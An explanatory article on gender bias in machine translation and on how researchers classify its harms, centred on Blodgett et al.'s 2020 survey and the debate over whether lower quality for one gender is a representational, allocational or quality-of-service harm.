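# Representational Harm and Lower Quality for One Group: Blodgett et al. (2020) and Gender Bias in Machine Translation

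## What bias, harm and gender mean in translation

Gender bias in machine translation is the tendency of automatic translators, such as Google Translate or DeepL, to handle references to women, men and non-binary people unequally. Its best-known form is the masculine default, in which the translator uses masculine words for someone the source text describes as a woman or whose gender it doesn't specify. Researchers have written about the problem since 2004. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues reviewed 133 papers on gender in automatic translation in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (2025) and concluded that the bias persists in every kind of system built over the period. Of the 108 papers that name gender bias as their subject, only 58 discuss the harm it could do to disadvantaged groups.

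*Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple case of such harm, in which a woman runs her own biography through a translator and has to correct the masculine references. Suppose she is translating from English into Italian, and the biography includes "I was born in Mumbai". A woman would write *sono nata* and a man *sono nato*, but the translator outputs *sono nato*. She has to find and correct that ending and every other one like it, which a man with the same biography would not have to do.

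It is less obvious what the problem is and whom it affects. If she notices the wrong endings, she loses time correcting them. If her Italian is too weak for her to notice, her Italian readers take her for a man. People who read many biographies translated this way also come across fewer women than the originals contain. Evidence of one of these problems is not necessarily evidence of the others.

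### Two kinds of harm

In statistics, "bias" usually means a systematic error in an estimate or sample, while in law it usually means a prejudgement that takes the place of the facts. The 2021 review by Savoldi and colleagues uses Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 definition for computer systems, under which a biased translation system systematically and unfairly discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. Counting pronouns can show that the discrimination is systematic, but showing that it is unfair requires an account of the harm.

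Much of this literature uses an account of harm that Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach gave in 2017 in *The Problem With Bias*, a paper for SIGCIS, a conference on the history of computing. Crawford, then at Microsoft Research, presented it to machine learning researchers that December in a keynote at NIPS, one of their main conferences.

An allocational harm (also called "allocative") occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly between social groups. Crawford's example, according to Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, was a hypothetical bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, a survey of research on bias in language technology, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) define a representational harm as one that occurs when a system shows a social group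 in a less favourable light, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. One of Crawford's examples was Google Photos labelling Black people as "gorillas", which was harmful even if nobody lost a loan or a job because of it.

Allocational and representational harms call for different evidence. According to the technology publisher Packt's notes on the keynote, an allocation happens at a definite moment and is easy to quantify, while representation works slowly, through attitudes and beliefs, and is hard to formalise or track. An auditor can compare a bank's refusal rates for women and men, but there are no similar records of how a label affects the people who see it.

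A representational harm can also lead to an allocational one. Latanya Sweeney reported in 2013 that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks, and she argued that these might sway an employer who looked up an applicant. Crawford thought the advertisements objectionable even outside hiring. According to *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), she also made the stronger claim in the same talk that the biases behind representational harm lie at the root of all allocational harm. That claim needs evidence for each step from bias to allocational harm. Sweeney observed the advertisements but inferred their effect on hiring.

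Savoldi and colleagues applied the scheme to translation in 2021 and divided representational harm into under-representation and stereotyping. Under-representation makes a group less visible in language, as when a translation system turns most of the women in a text into men or has no form for a non-binary person. Stereotyping spreads negative generalisations about a group, as when the Italian *professoressa* becomes "teacher" in English but *professore* becomes "professor". Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, list another type from Crawford's talk, ex-nomination, which is relevant to the masculine default. It treats one group as the norm by leaving it unnamed, as in "politician" beside "female politician".

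In the 2021 review, the woman's extra work on her biography counts as an allocational harm because the translation system is itself a resource. Other researchers, however, class worse performance for one group as a representational harm.

### How languages mark gender

How often a translator has to deal with gender depends on the pair of languages. Linguists distinguish three groups. Genderless languages such as Turkish and Finnish use one pronoun for "he" and "she" and mark gender only in a few words, mostly for relatives and forms of address (Finnish has *sisko* for sister and *veli* for brother). Notional gender languages such as English and Danish also have gendered pronouns, and English has a few pairs like "actor" and "actress". In grammatical gender languages such as Spanish, Italian and Arabic, every noun belongs to a class, and articles, adjectives and some verb forms change to agree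 with it. The class is arbitrary for most things (the moon is masculine in German and feminine in French), but for people it generally follows the person's gender.

The sentence "He/She is a good friend", which Savoldi and colleagues use as their illustration, looks like this in one language from each group:

| Language | About a man | About a woman | Words that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | O iyi bir arkadaş | O iyi bir arkadaş | 0 |
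| English | He is a good friend | She is a good friend | 1 |
| Spanish | Él es un buen amigo | Ella es una buena amiga | 4 |

A translator working from English into Spanish has to carry gender over. In "She is a good friend", the word "she" determines the form of four Spanish words (*Ella es una buena amiga*), so *un buen amigo* would be a mistake. A translator working from Turkish into Spanish has to add gender, because the Turkish pronoun *o* doesn't indicate it and Spanish has no ordinary way to leave it open. Some Spanish speakers have coined neutral endings, as in *Elle es une buene amigue*, but the Spanish language academy has rejected such forms for official use. From English into Turkish, the gender is lost.

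Translation from English into Italian or Spanish involves both tasks, sometimes within one text. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) quote two sentences from English Wikipedia biographies that show the difference. "She was appointed Archdeacon of Lismore" specifies the gender needed for an Italian translation, while "Hatoyama worked as assistant professor" does not. First-person sentences usually do not specify it either, which makes autobiographical text awkward to translate. "The professor helped the kid" does not specify either person's gender, so it has four Spanish versions, even counting only masculine and feminine forms.

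Whether a source is ambiguous can also depend on how much of it the translator processes at once. A biography may have "she" in its first sentence and only a surname in its fifth. A human translator can use the "she" when translating the fifth sentence, but a system that translates each sentence separately can't. Most research has the same limitation, as 118 of the 133 papers in the 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues work with single sentences.

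When the source gives no gender, neither a masculine nor a feminine translation is an error in itself. Daphne du Maurier never states the gender of the cook in her novel *Rebecca*, so human translators into five languages with grammatical gender had to make the cook a man or a woman. On 20 February 2025, both DeepL and Google Translate turned the Finnish *Hän on lääkäri. Hän on sairaanhoitaja* into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse", although *hän* can mean either "he" or "she". That translation may well be true of the people in question. The problem arises when a system regularly makes doctors men and nurses women across many sentences.

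### Why masculine forms become the default

A translation system can favor men without anyone programming it to, because it learns from text in which men occur more often. In Europarl, a widely used collection of speeches from the European Parliament, women speak only 30% of the sentences. A neural translator learns from a vast number of sentences paired with their translations. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns mostly from text in single languages and becomes usable for translation after further training on instructions. Both produce a translation piece by piece, at each step assigning a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, given the source and the translation so far. Training raises the probability of whatever occurs often in the training text. The model therefore uses the more frequent form when nothing in the source points to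 a woman, or when it gives too little weight to what does.

The way a system chooses words from a model's probabilities can make the imbalance worse. Suppose a model gives *professore* a probability of 70% and *professoressa* 30% as the Italian for "professor". Sampling at random from those probabilities would make about three professors in ten women, while always choosing the more probable word would make them all men. Many translation systems use beam search, which is closer to the second method. It keeps a few of the most probable partial translations at each step and outputs the highest-scoring one at the end. Roberts and colleagues showed in 2020 that beam search is skewed towards the more frequent masculine pronouns in a way that random sampling is not. This helps explain why translation systems exaggerate the imbalance in their training data.

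Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science at Stanford, encountered the masculine default in an article about herself. After a visit to Spain, she put the article through Google Translate and got "he says", "he thinks" and occasionally "it wrote", as she recalled in Mètode's *Interview with Londa Schiebinger*. She attributed the error to the greater frequency of "he said" in English. The ratio of "he said" to "she said" had fallen from about four to one in 1968 to about two to one, but a system that picks the more common form outputs "he said" at either ratio. Frequency explains only part of the error, because the article also contained several feminine references that should have overridden the default, and the system failed to use them.

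That system was an older, statistical translator, but later ones show the same bias. In tests for *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translations, the language model TowerLLM and the neural translator mBART both produced too many masculine forms and too few feminine ones in Italian, particularly where the English was neutral or ambiguous. *ConGA* warns that such output may enter the training data of later systems and bias them further.

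Training and design can change the masculine default. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) measured which gender a language model assigns when the English has only "they", and found that training on instructions weakened the masculine default. In 2018, Google Translate began to show both a feminine and a masculine translation for single words such as "professor", where it had previously shown only one.

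### BLEU and COMET

Researchers often judge translation systems by automatic scores, and BLEU and COMET recur throughout the work on gender. BLEU measures how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. If a system outputs *sono nato a Mumbai* and the reference is *sono nata a Mumbai*, three of the four words match, as does one of the three two-word sequences. The wrong ending lowers the score exactly as much as any other wrong word in the same place would, so readers cannot tell from the score alone that the translation has changed the speaker from a woman to a man.

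COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. It can score a good translation highly even when the wording differs from the reference, but how heavily it penalises a wrong gender depends on what it learned from those ratings. A translation system can therefore have a high average score and still default strongly to the masculine. The Google Translate output that Savoldi and colleagues used in 2024 scored between 82.3 and 85.3 on COMET, on a scale that runs to about 100, and they considered its quality high. Yet many of those translations had to be corrected to describe a woman, while most could describe a man without any changes.

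Scores also depend on the choice of test sentences. If a general test set contains mostly masculine references, a translator scores higher by defaulting to the masculine.

### The person written about, the user and the reader

In the biography case, the woman is both the user of the translator and the person the text is about. Often these are different people. If a male journalist translates an article about a female physicist, he has to correct any errors, and if he doesn't, she may never find out. The extra work therefore depends on the gender of the person mentioned, not the user's. To conclude that a translator serves women worse, one must also assume that women translate texts about women, including themselves, more often than men do. That assumption is safe for CVs and personal letters but much weaker for news.

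The person written about may have no contact with the system. Savoldi and colleagues give the example of a web search for women scientists that leads to automatically translated pages with masculine job titles. They expect such pages to make the women feel that their identity does not count, and point to research linking misrepresentation of a group to its members' self-esteem.

Besides losing time, users can lose some of their own writing style in translation. In 2020, Hovy and colleagues ran online reviews through commercial translators, then had software guess the writers' age and gender from the translations. The guesses shifted towards older and male. This can happen even when the text doesn't mention the writer's gender.

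Readers are the least able to notice these problems, because modern translations are fluent and a wrong gender leaves no visible flaw. An Italian who reads *professore* cannot tell whether the English original referred to a man, a woman or someone whose gender was not stated. The 2021 review names two long-term risks. Readers may come to see high positions as men's positions, and they may take the dominant group's way of speaking to be the correct one. The review does not measure either risk.

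## The 2020 survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology

A researcher who calls a translator biased is judging some of its behaviour to be wrong. Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language technology to see whether researchers explain such judgements. They found that most of the papers did not critically examine what makes a system biased. To sort the papers, they borrowed the 2017 distinction between allocational and representational harms.

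Blodgett et al. (2020) give "racial bias" as an example of a term used for different problems. Some researchers used it for software that associates African American names with unpleasant words, which is a problem with how a system portrays people. Others used it for filters that rate tweets in African-American English as more offensive than other tweets, which is a problem with how a system treats the people who write them. If a paper mentions only "racial bias", readers have to work out which problem it is about.

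### Finding and sorting the papers

Blodgett and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, for papers from before May 2020 with the keywords "bias" or "fairness". They kept papers about social bias and dropped those that used the terms in other senses, such as inductive bias (the assumptions built into a learning algorithm). They then followed citations to and from these papers. They also checked the leading conferences on machine learning, human-computer interaction and the web, but found nothing new there. They left out work on speech and papers that use language software to measure prejudice in society.

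More than a third of the papers (54) are about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar numbers. Another 20 papers are about coreference resolution, which means working out whom a word like "she" refers to. Only eight are about machine translation.

Blodgett et al. sorted each paper by its motivation and again by its technique. A motivation was any description of the problem that prompted the work, including any stated argument for why the system's behaviour is wrong (normative reasoning). A technique was a quantitative method for measuring or reducing bias. Papers could fall into several categories, so both columns add up to more than 146.

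| Category | What it covers | Motivation | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocational harms | Unfair distribution of resources, such as credit, or opportunities, such as jobs | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | Spreading negative generalisations about a social group | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harms | Differences in system performance between groups, language that misrepresents the groups' shares of the population, or language that denigrates a group | 52 | 43 |
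| Questionable correlations | Links between a system's behaviour and language typically associated with a group | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | An unclear description of bias, or none | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys, frameworks and meta-analyses | Overviews and analyses of other work | 20 | 20 |

A questionable correlation is a suspicious pattern that no one has yet tied to a harm. For example, software that rates the emotion in a sentence may give a different score when a name common among white Americans is replaced with one common among Black Americans. Someone still has to explain whom the different score would hurt.

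Under this scheme, a translator that works less well for women causes them representational harm. Blodgett and colleagues describe their categories as an adaptation and extension of the earlier scheme, but give no argument for counting performance differences as representational harm. A footnote explains only that the category is so broad because the papers differed most clearly in whether they were about stereotyping, and most of the others were too unclear to divide further. Readers therefore cannot tell from the totals of 52 and 43 how many papers were about performance and how many were about insulting or misleading language.

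### What the papers left out

Blodgett and colleagues found that 16% of the papers gave only a vague motivation or none. One paper, for instance, said that biased embeddings implicate many systems in "scaling up social injustice", without explaining what the injustice was or how an embedding contributes to it.

The survey also found no apparent normative concern in 32% of the papers. Many of these, including a 2020 paper on translation by Saunders and Byrne, treated bias as an engineering fault in which a system learns a misleading pattern and makes more errors. By contrast, a paper on text classification argued that software should judge a sentence by its meaning and not by whether it contains a word like "gay" or "black". Though brief, this argument appeals to a principle that readers can accept or reject.

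Even papers with a clear motivation often didn't identify the people at risk. Brunet and colleagues warned in 2019 that using embeddings in translation systems or hiring tools might perpetuate "problematic biases". They didn't say what such a bias would look like in a translation, or whether it would hurt the user, the reader or the person described in the text.

Blodgett et al. also found that 16% of the papers conflated representational and allocational harms. These papers typically named an immediate representational harm, such as stereotyping, and then a more distant allocational one, usually that software might reject women's CVs. They used the distant harm to justify the research even when nobody had measured it. According to the survey's appendix, 27 of the 30 papers that mention an allocational harm also mention a representational one.

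The clearest mismatch between motivation and technique also involves allocational harms. Thirty papers gave these harms as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them, and none of the four was about translation. According to the appendix, two of those four had vague motivations, so 28 of the 30 papers had no technique for the allocational harm they mentioned. This may be partly because researchers can test an embedding for stereotypes using only the embedding, but to test for an allocational harm they need a decision about people, such as which applicants get an interview.

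Blodgett and colleagues found that papers rarely drew on research from outside language technology, except in work on stereotypes. One common test of embeddings is modelled on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how strongly people associate a group with an idea. Other researchers drew on studies of the "double bind", in which women who succeed at stereotypically male tasks seem less likeable than equally successful men.

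Nearly all of the papers looked for bias in a system's outputs, and many also looked in its training data, but few considered the choices people make while building it. One exception was a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, who told some of the people labelling tweets for training that a tweet's wording might reflect a dialect. These labellers were significantly less likely to mark tweets with features of African-American English as offensive, so some of the apparent bias came from the instructions.

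### The translation papers

Blodgett and colleagues compared two translation papers from 2019 to show that researchers studying the same task can mean different things by "bias". Cho and colleagues studied translation into English from Korean, which can leave a person's gender open. They objected that translation systems routinely pick gendered English pronouns, which makes the output unfair and might offend users. Stanovsky and colleagues studied translation out of English when the source does state the gender. They were concerned that translation systems learn stereotypes from their training data and apply them where they are irrelevant.

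The survey's table of examples lists the motivation of Cho and colleagues under questionable correlations and other representational harms, and their technique under questionable correlations only. The full lists in the appendix classify the technique the same way but also place the motivation under stereotyping. For Stanovsky and colleagues, the table and the lists match. Their motivation and technique both fall under stereotyping and questionable correlations. The technique also falls under other representational harms because it measures differences in performance. So they tested whether translation systems work less well for one gender, although the motivation quoted in the survey mentions only stereotypes.

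The appendix also sorts several other translation papers. Font and Costa-jussà tried to reduce gender bias in English-to-Spanish translation, and Prates and colleagues tested Google Translate on sentences about occupations. Hovy and colleagues ran the experiment with translated online reviews.

| Paper | Motivation | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Stereotyping, other representational harms, questionable correlations | Questionable correlations |
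| Stanovsky and colleagues | Stereotyping, questionable correlations | Stereotyping, other representational harms, questionable correlations |
| Font and Costa-jussà | Allocational harms, stereotyping, other representational harms | Other representational harms, questionable correlations |
| Prates and colleagues | Vague or unstated | Stereotyping |
| Saunders and Byrne | Questionable correlations | Stereotyping, other representational harms, questionable correlations |
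| Hovy and colleagues | Other representational harms | Other representational harms |

The two columns agree only for Hovy and colleagues. A measurement can still be correct when they don't match, and Prates and colleagues could count masculine pronouns correctly without explaining why the count matters. But although Font and Costa-jussà gave allocational harms as a reason for their work, their technique doesn't show whether translation bias causes anyone to lose or miss out on a job.

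### Three recommendations and a case study

Blodgett and colleagues first recommend that researchers draw on what sociolinguists, anthropologists and psychologists know about language and social hierarchies, and that they treat representational harms as harmful in their own right. They argue that people pass on beliefs about groups through language, including the labels they use for those groups. Supporters of gender-fair language, for example, hope that writing about women and men more equally will lead to more equal standing. If misrepresentation is already a harm, a researcher who finds it can justify the study without imagining a system, such as a CV filter, in which it would cause further harm.

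Blodgett et al. also ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, how, to whom and why, and to spell out the values behind that judgement, even if they seem obvious. This would let others check whether a measure fits the harm.

The remaining recommendation is to study how affected people use language technology and to question who has the power to decide what gets built. A company that retrains a biased system keeps that power, and it may never ask whether the system should exist. One question Blodgett et al. propose is what extra burdens a community bears when a system works badly for it. The woman correcting her translated biography bears such a burden.

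The survey applies these ideas to African-American English, a variety spoken mainly by Black people in the United States. Researchers had shown that several basic tools, such as those that identify a text's language or label its parts of speech, work less well on text with features of this variety. Others had shown that toxicity filters, which look for abusive posts, rate such text as more offensive. Blodgett and colleagues criticise four papers on the basic tools, two of them Blodgett's own, for reporting only the difference in performance.

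The papers on toxicity filters also describe what might follow from the difference in performance. People might think worse of African-American English, and platforms might remove more posts written in it. Its speakers might also have to change how they write to avoid this. Lost posts and extra effort are hard to describe as problems of portrayal, so one such difference can lead to more than one kind of harm.

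Blodgett et al. argue that even these papers leave out the history that makes the difference serious. Linguists have shown for decades that African-American English follows grammatical rules, yet many people still regard it as bad English. Its speakers face penalties for it in schools and when they look for housing, and courts have misunderstood or disbelieved their testimony. A filter that marks the variety as offensive repeats a judgement that already harms its speakers in these settings.

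The same history can also influence commercial decisions. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin describes an Apple employee working on English dialects for the voice assistant Siri who asked about African-American English. His boss replied that Apple's products were for the "premium market". Blodgett and colleagues connect this reply to the policies that kept Black Americans from building wealth.

This reasoning gives readers much more to assess than a difference in accuracy does. However, the evidence on schools, housing and courts concerns how people treat speakers, and it does not measure how much a toxicity filter adds to that treatment.

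### How much the sorting depends on judgement

Blodgett and colleagues had to judge what each paper's motivation was, and they don't report how often different readers would agree. In their notes, they say they counted a paper on dialogue systems under questionable correlations because of one sentence, and would otherwise have called its motivation vague. They dropped another paper from the survey because they couldn't determine what its user study measured.

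Ten of the papers were entries in a 2019 competition on resolving pronouns. Blodgett et al. kept them out of the vague category because competition papers have little reason to discuss bias in depth. Including all ten would have raised the category's share from 16% to 23%.

Blodgett and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the figure of 32% for papers without normative concerns, but it matches the share of papers with questionable correlations as a motivation (47 of 146). If those are the papers they meant, the figure is too high, because the appendix also lists 32 of the 47 under at least one harm. Only 15 papers, about 10% of the total, would then have no harm attached.

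The table of examples and the appendix also differ slightly. The appendix lists an extra motivation for one paper on sentiment analysis, as it does for the paper by Cho and colleagues. The table sorts only the passages it quotes, so the extra motivations may come from elsewhere in the papers. The survey's introduction also cites a 2018 translation paper by Vanmassenhove and colleagues as work on bias, but none of the category lists includes it.

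These problems make the percentages approximate, but they hardly affect the finding about allocational harms. The survey counted 30 papers that gave these harms as a motivation and four whose techniques addressed them. If the true numbers were equal, the authors would have had to misread many papers to get that result.

The classification of performance differences is less settled. The 2019 literature review *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* uses Crawford's version of the same distinction, but it classes better performance for the majority gender as an allocation problem, while the 2020 survey classes such differences as representational harm.

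Researchers also disagree about what "bias" means. For Blodgett and colleagues, analysing bias always involves deciding that some behaviour is harmful. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, endorse the survey's call for clearer definitions but argue that bias is only a slant, which may be good or bad. They imagine a system that offers flu vaccine to older adults before younger ones, which favours one age group with good reason. The disagreement is mostly about vocabulary, since under either usage a researcher must show separately that a slant does harm. But it matters to anyone who sets out to remove all bias, which Ghosh and Wilson consider impossible.

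### Whether practice changed

The most direct response to the survey came from the Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing (GeBNLP). For its 2020 meeting, the organisers asked every author for a bias statement explaining which behaviour the paper treats as biased and why it is harmful. The idea came from the survey, and *How to Write a Bias Statement* (Hardmeier, Costa-jussà and colleagues, 2021), which Blodgett co-wrote, explains it. Each submission went to a reviewer with a background in the humanities or social sciences, who paid particular attention to the statement. Several authors said these reviewers gave them useful suggestions and reading.

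The guide's example of a weak statement is that biased embeddings can lead to biased systems and contribute to social injustice. Its example of a strong statement is that coreference systems that treat gender as fixed and binary are harmful because they erase or exclude non-binary and transgender people. The strong statement specifies who is harmed and how, so a reviewer can ask whether the paper's test includes any of those people.

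The guide's full-length example statement, from a paper on embeddings that link occupations to men or women, is explicit but incomplete. According to the statement, these links perpetuate stereotypes about what each gender can do. It cites a study in which a confidence gap predicts the pay gap among science and engineering graduates. That study supports a link between confidence and pay, but the statement offers no evidence that embeddings, or the software built on them, affect anyone's confidence.

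Hardmeier and colleagues also changed the survey's category of other representational harms when they copied it. The survey lists performance differences, misrepresentation and denigrating language as three separate items, but the guide presents the last two as if they were examples of the first. An author who followed the guide could easily conclude that unequal performance means insulting or misleading language, when it may just mean more errors.

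The organisers kept the requirement for a bias statement in their later calls for papers, including GeBNLP's *Workshop on "Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing", August 16, Thailand ACL* (2024) and GeBNLP's *Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2025). The first call for the 2026 meeting, which Basta (2026) posted as *Call for Papers*, has no mention of a bias statement, though the organisers do ask authors in it to go beyond binary definitions of gender. They may still require the statement in other instructions.

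Outside the workshop, there is less sign of change. In 2021, Stańczak and Augenstein still found that papers on gender bias often used definitions that covered only one of its many forms. Ghosh and Wilson later reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI, published over about ten years at four major venues, and found that 155 (82%) either did not define bias or defined it only by a formula. Of the 155, 61 gave examples in place of a definition. One of these, a paper on translation, used the sentence "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy" to explain how a system might wrongly make the doctor a man.

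Researchers evidently knew of the survey, which had more than 1,400 citations by early 2025, but only three of the 189 papers explicitly referred to its advice when defining bias. Others cited it mostly for its definitions of allocational and representational harms.

The review by Ghosh and Wilson is weaker evidence on whether practice improved after 2020. According to its abstract, 94 of the 155 papers that do not define bias are from the last five years, but its introduction gives the figure as 74 of 136. Neither figure shows a trend without the number of papers from each period that did define bias. The standard is also strict, because a precise formula does not count as a definition. Readers can learn from a formula exactly what a researcher measured, but not why the result is harmful.

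Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, applied questions modelled on the survey to 20 papers from 2025. The standard was more lenient and the result very different, with 75% of the papers judged to define bias concretely. However, only 45% gave clear normative reasoning, and 60% identified the people directly affected only vaguely or not at all. This was a small course project on cultural bias, and some of its judgements are doubtful. For example, the passage Bhandari quotes as a good definition mostly describes which job interviews the researchers compared. The figures are useful mainly as a reminder that a paper can define bias without arguing that it is harmful.

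The best evidence on whether translation research has changed is the 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues. Besides the 58 papers that discuss harm, they found 50 that treat gender bias purely as a technical matter or a difference between languages. Attention to the social side did not rise steadily over the decade, and papers that used wider research on gender, language and inequality remained extremely rare. Two of the reviewers each read half of the papers and discussed the borderline cases, so these counts also depend on judgement. Even so, the survey's recommendations do not seem to have become normal practice in translation research.

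Researchers were slower still to involve people outside their own field. In a 2024 review of 105 papers on gender in translation, Savoldi and colleagues found that only 24 used people to measure bias. In 18 of these, evaluators, often linguists, checked translations or helped to validate an automatic score. Five surveyed people the technology might affect, and one involved them in the research itself. The larger 2025 review includes 27 papers with human evaluators, 12 with surveys and again one with a participatory design.

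An evaluator can confirm that *sono nato* is wrong for a woman without knowing how long she would take to correct it or whether she would notice it. Every survey paper in both reviews also dealt with non-binary language as well as feminine and masculine forms. Savoldi and colleagues therefore published their 2024 review with an experiment that timed people as they corrected translations, the first such study they knew of.

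## Which kind of harm is lower quality for one group?

Suppose a test shows that a translation system makes more mistakes in sentences about women than in sentences about men. Researchers have called results like this a representational harm, an allocational harm, a quality-of-service harm (harm done when a system works less well for one group than for another) or a mixture of these. The choice of name matters because it implies who is harmed. A representational harm affects how people see women, whereas an allocational or quality-of-service harm means that some people get less than others.

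### Lower quality as a representational harm

*MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022), from a team at Amazon, provides a set of English test sentences with reference translations in eight languages. Many of the sentences form counterfactual pairs, which differ only in gender. One sentence describes a woman who was educated and permanently scarred by dour nuns, and its counterpart describes a man who had the same experience with dour monks.

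The test set has two main scores. Gender accuracy is the share of translations that keep the gender stated in the source. The gender quality gap compares the BLEU scores of the masculine and feminine versions. Currey and colleagues use the gap to measure "representational bias", by which they mean lower quality for one gender. They cite the 2020 survey for this term and, like the survey, give no argument for classifying worse performance this way.

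The term "representational harm" fits some mistakes better than others. If a French translation uses *éduqué* instead of *éduquée* for the nuns' pupil, that word describes her as a man. If the translation gets the ending right but mistranslates "dour", and doesn't make that mistake with the monks, the quality gap also widens, although the translation still describes her as a woman. Currey and colleagues introduced the gap to catch differences in general quality that gender accuracy misses. So they use "representational" for the quality gap, which has less to do with how a translation represents people than gender accuracy does.

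Their choice can still be defended. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, argue that systems for images and language seldom distribute opportunities or resources, and so are less prone to allocational harms. Their outputs instead affect what people believe about social groups, and therefore the groups' standing in society. Blodgett, Barocas and Wallach, three of the four people who wrote the 2020 survey, also co-wrote this paper. It is about software that labels images, but if the argument also holds for translation systems, the main harm of a poor translation of a sentence about a woman is its effect on how people see women.

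In *A Tale of Pronouns*, Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2023) name only representational harms in their bias statement. They tested language models on WinoMT, a set of English sentences that each mention two occupations and use a pronoun for one of them. They define a biased model as one that relies on stereotypes about men's and women's roles, and warn that such models portray women less favourably than men.

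Their scores, however, measure differences in performance. One compares sentences that match stereotypes with sentences that contradict them. This fits their definition, since a model that gets the gender right for a female nurse but not for a female mechanic is probably following a stereotype. Another compares sentences about men with sentences about women, so it also picks up a masculine default. The models often used masculine forms even for occupations that people associate with women. Translating a female nurse as a man makes women less visible, which is also a representational harm. But it isn't the harm Attanasio and colleagues describe, because it follows no stereotype and doesn't make women look bad.

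### Lower quality as an allocational harm

Fleisig and Fellbaum (2022) classify the gap differently in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning*. They define representation bias as misrepresenting a social category and allocation bias as decreased performance for that category, crediting both ideas to Crawford. They tried to reduce bias in a language model by training it against an adversary, a second model that predicted gender from the first model's internal representation of a sentence.

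Fleisig and Fellbaum say that a translator shows allocation bias if it mistranslates sentences about women but not sentences about men, or if it mistranslates people in unexpected roles, such as female mechanics or male nurses, but not people in expected ones. They say that mistakes about unexpected roles show both allocation and representation bias, because the translator performs unequally and reinforces a stereotype. A count of these mistakes therefore can't measure the two harms separately.

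It is less clear who is denied what when a sentence about a woman is translated badly. Crawford's hypothetical bank refuses a mortgage to a particular woman. With a bad translation, the person who loses something must be someone who needed the translation, and the definition of allocation bias doesn't specify who that is.

Fleisig and Fellbaum cite studies of job advertisements for male-dominated occupations. When an advertisement used a masculine form such as "chairman" instead of "chairperson", women were less likely to apply and people judged female applicants a poorer fit. A translation system that made a neutral advertisement masculine might therefore keep women from getting jobs, which would be an allocational harm in Crawford's sense. But the cause would be the masculine wording, not low quality. Many readers would accept a masculine job title as a correct translation of a neutral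 one, and it could still discourage women from applying.

The paper's test of fairness, called demographic parity, also shows how awkwardly the idea of allocation fits translation. A system meets it if

P(Ŷ = ŷ) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | Z = z),

where Ŷ is the system's output and Z is gender. In words, each output must be equally likely whatever the person's gender. For a bank, this means approving the same share of women and men. For a translator, it would mean that "she is a mechanic" and "he is a mechanic" had to come out the same in French, which would make one of them wrong. Fleisig and Fellbaum avoid this by trying to remove only the gender information that a correct translation doesn't need.

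Savoldi and colleagues had already suggested in 2021 that a woman who has to correct a machine translation of her own biography might get less from a public service than a man would. Her extra work comes from the system misrepresenting her, so they say a representational harm can directly imply an allocational one.

This contradicts the argument of Katzman and colleagues less than it seems to. They consider what a system distributes, and a translator distributes neither loans nor jobs. Savoldi and colleagues consider who benefits from the system itself, and a translator can benefit some people less than others even if it does no harm through what it distributes.

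Savoldi and colleagues also sorted earlier studies by type of harm, and their choices suggest when they think the allocational harm occurs. They list it for a 2018 study by Vanmassenhove and colleagues, which compared translations of speeches by women and men in the European Parliament. In a French translation, "I'm happy" should become *je suis heureuse* if the speaker is a woman and *je suis heureux* if the speaker is a man. They list only representational harms for WinoMT, whose sentences describe third parties such as a lawyer and a hairdresser. They also apply the allocational label to the methods of reducing bias that deal with the gender of speakers or listeners. The distinction makes sense because speakers are more likely than third parties to need the translation themselves.

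A study by Hovy and colleagues doesn't fit this pattern. It looked at people's own writing and found that translation made reviewers sound older and more male. Yet it is listed only under under-representation by Savoldi and colleagues, who extend that term to cover language used by a group as well as language about it. A woman whose translated review no longer sounds like her has arguably received worse service too, so the study could have had both labels.

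Gupta, Ramesh and Singh (2021) use much the same reasoning in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Hindi-English Machine Translation*. They call it a direct representational harm when a system under-represents one group in areas such as careers and mathematics and another in family and art. They add that translation errors can contribute to allocational harms by making the system less useful to some people, and they refer to the biography example.

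However, they measured how strongly embeddings link gendered words to other words and counted the pronouns in English translations of Hindi sentences that leave gender open, and neither test measures usefulness. They recommend always translating such sentences with "they". A translator could do this perfectly and still leave a woman to change "they" to "she" throughout her biography.

### Lower quality as a separate harm

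In *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024), Garg, Gheini and colleagues at Apple present a system that offers every valid combination of genders when the source text doesn't specify them. "The secretary was angry with the boss" has four versions in Spanish, because each person can be a man or a woman. Earlier systems offered at most two, one with both people masculine and one with both feminine, so neither would suit someone writing about a male secretary and a female boss.

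In their bias statement, Garg and colleagues say that offering only one version causes representational harm when the choice reflects a stereotype, such as one about occupations. They say it also causes quality-of-service harm by failing users who need a different gender. They cite the 2020 survey and a 2020 paper by Madaio and colleagues, although the survey has no separate category for quality of service.

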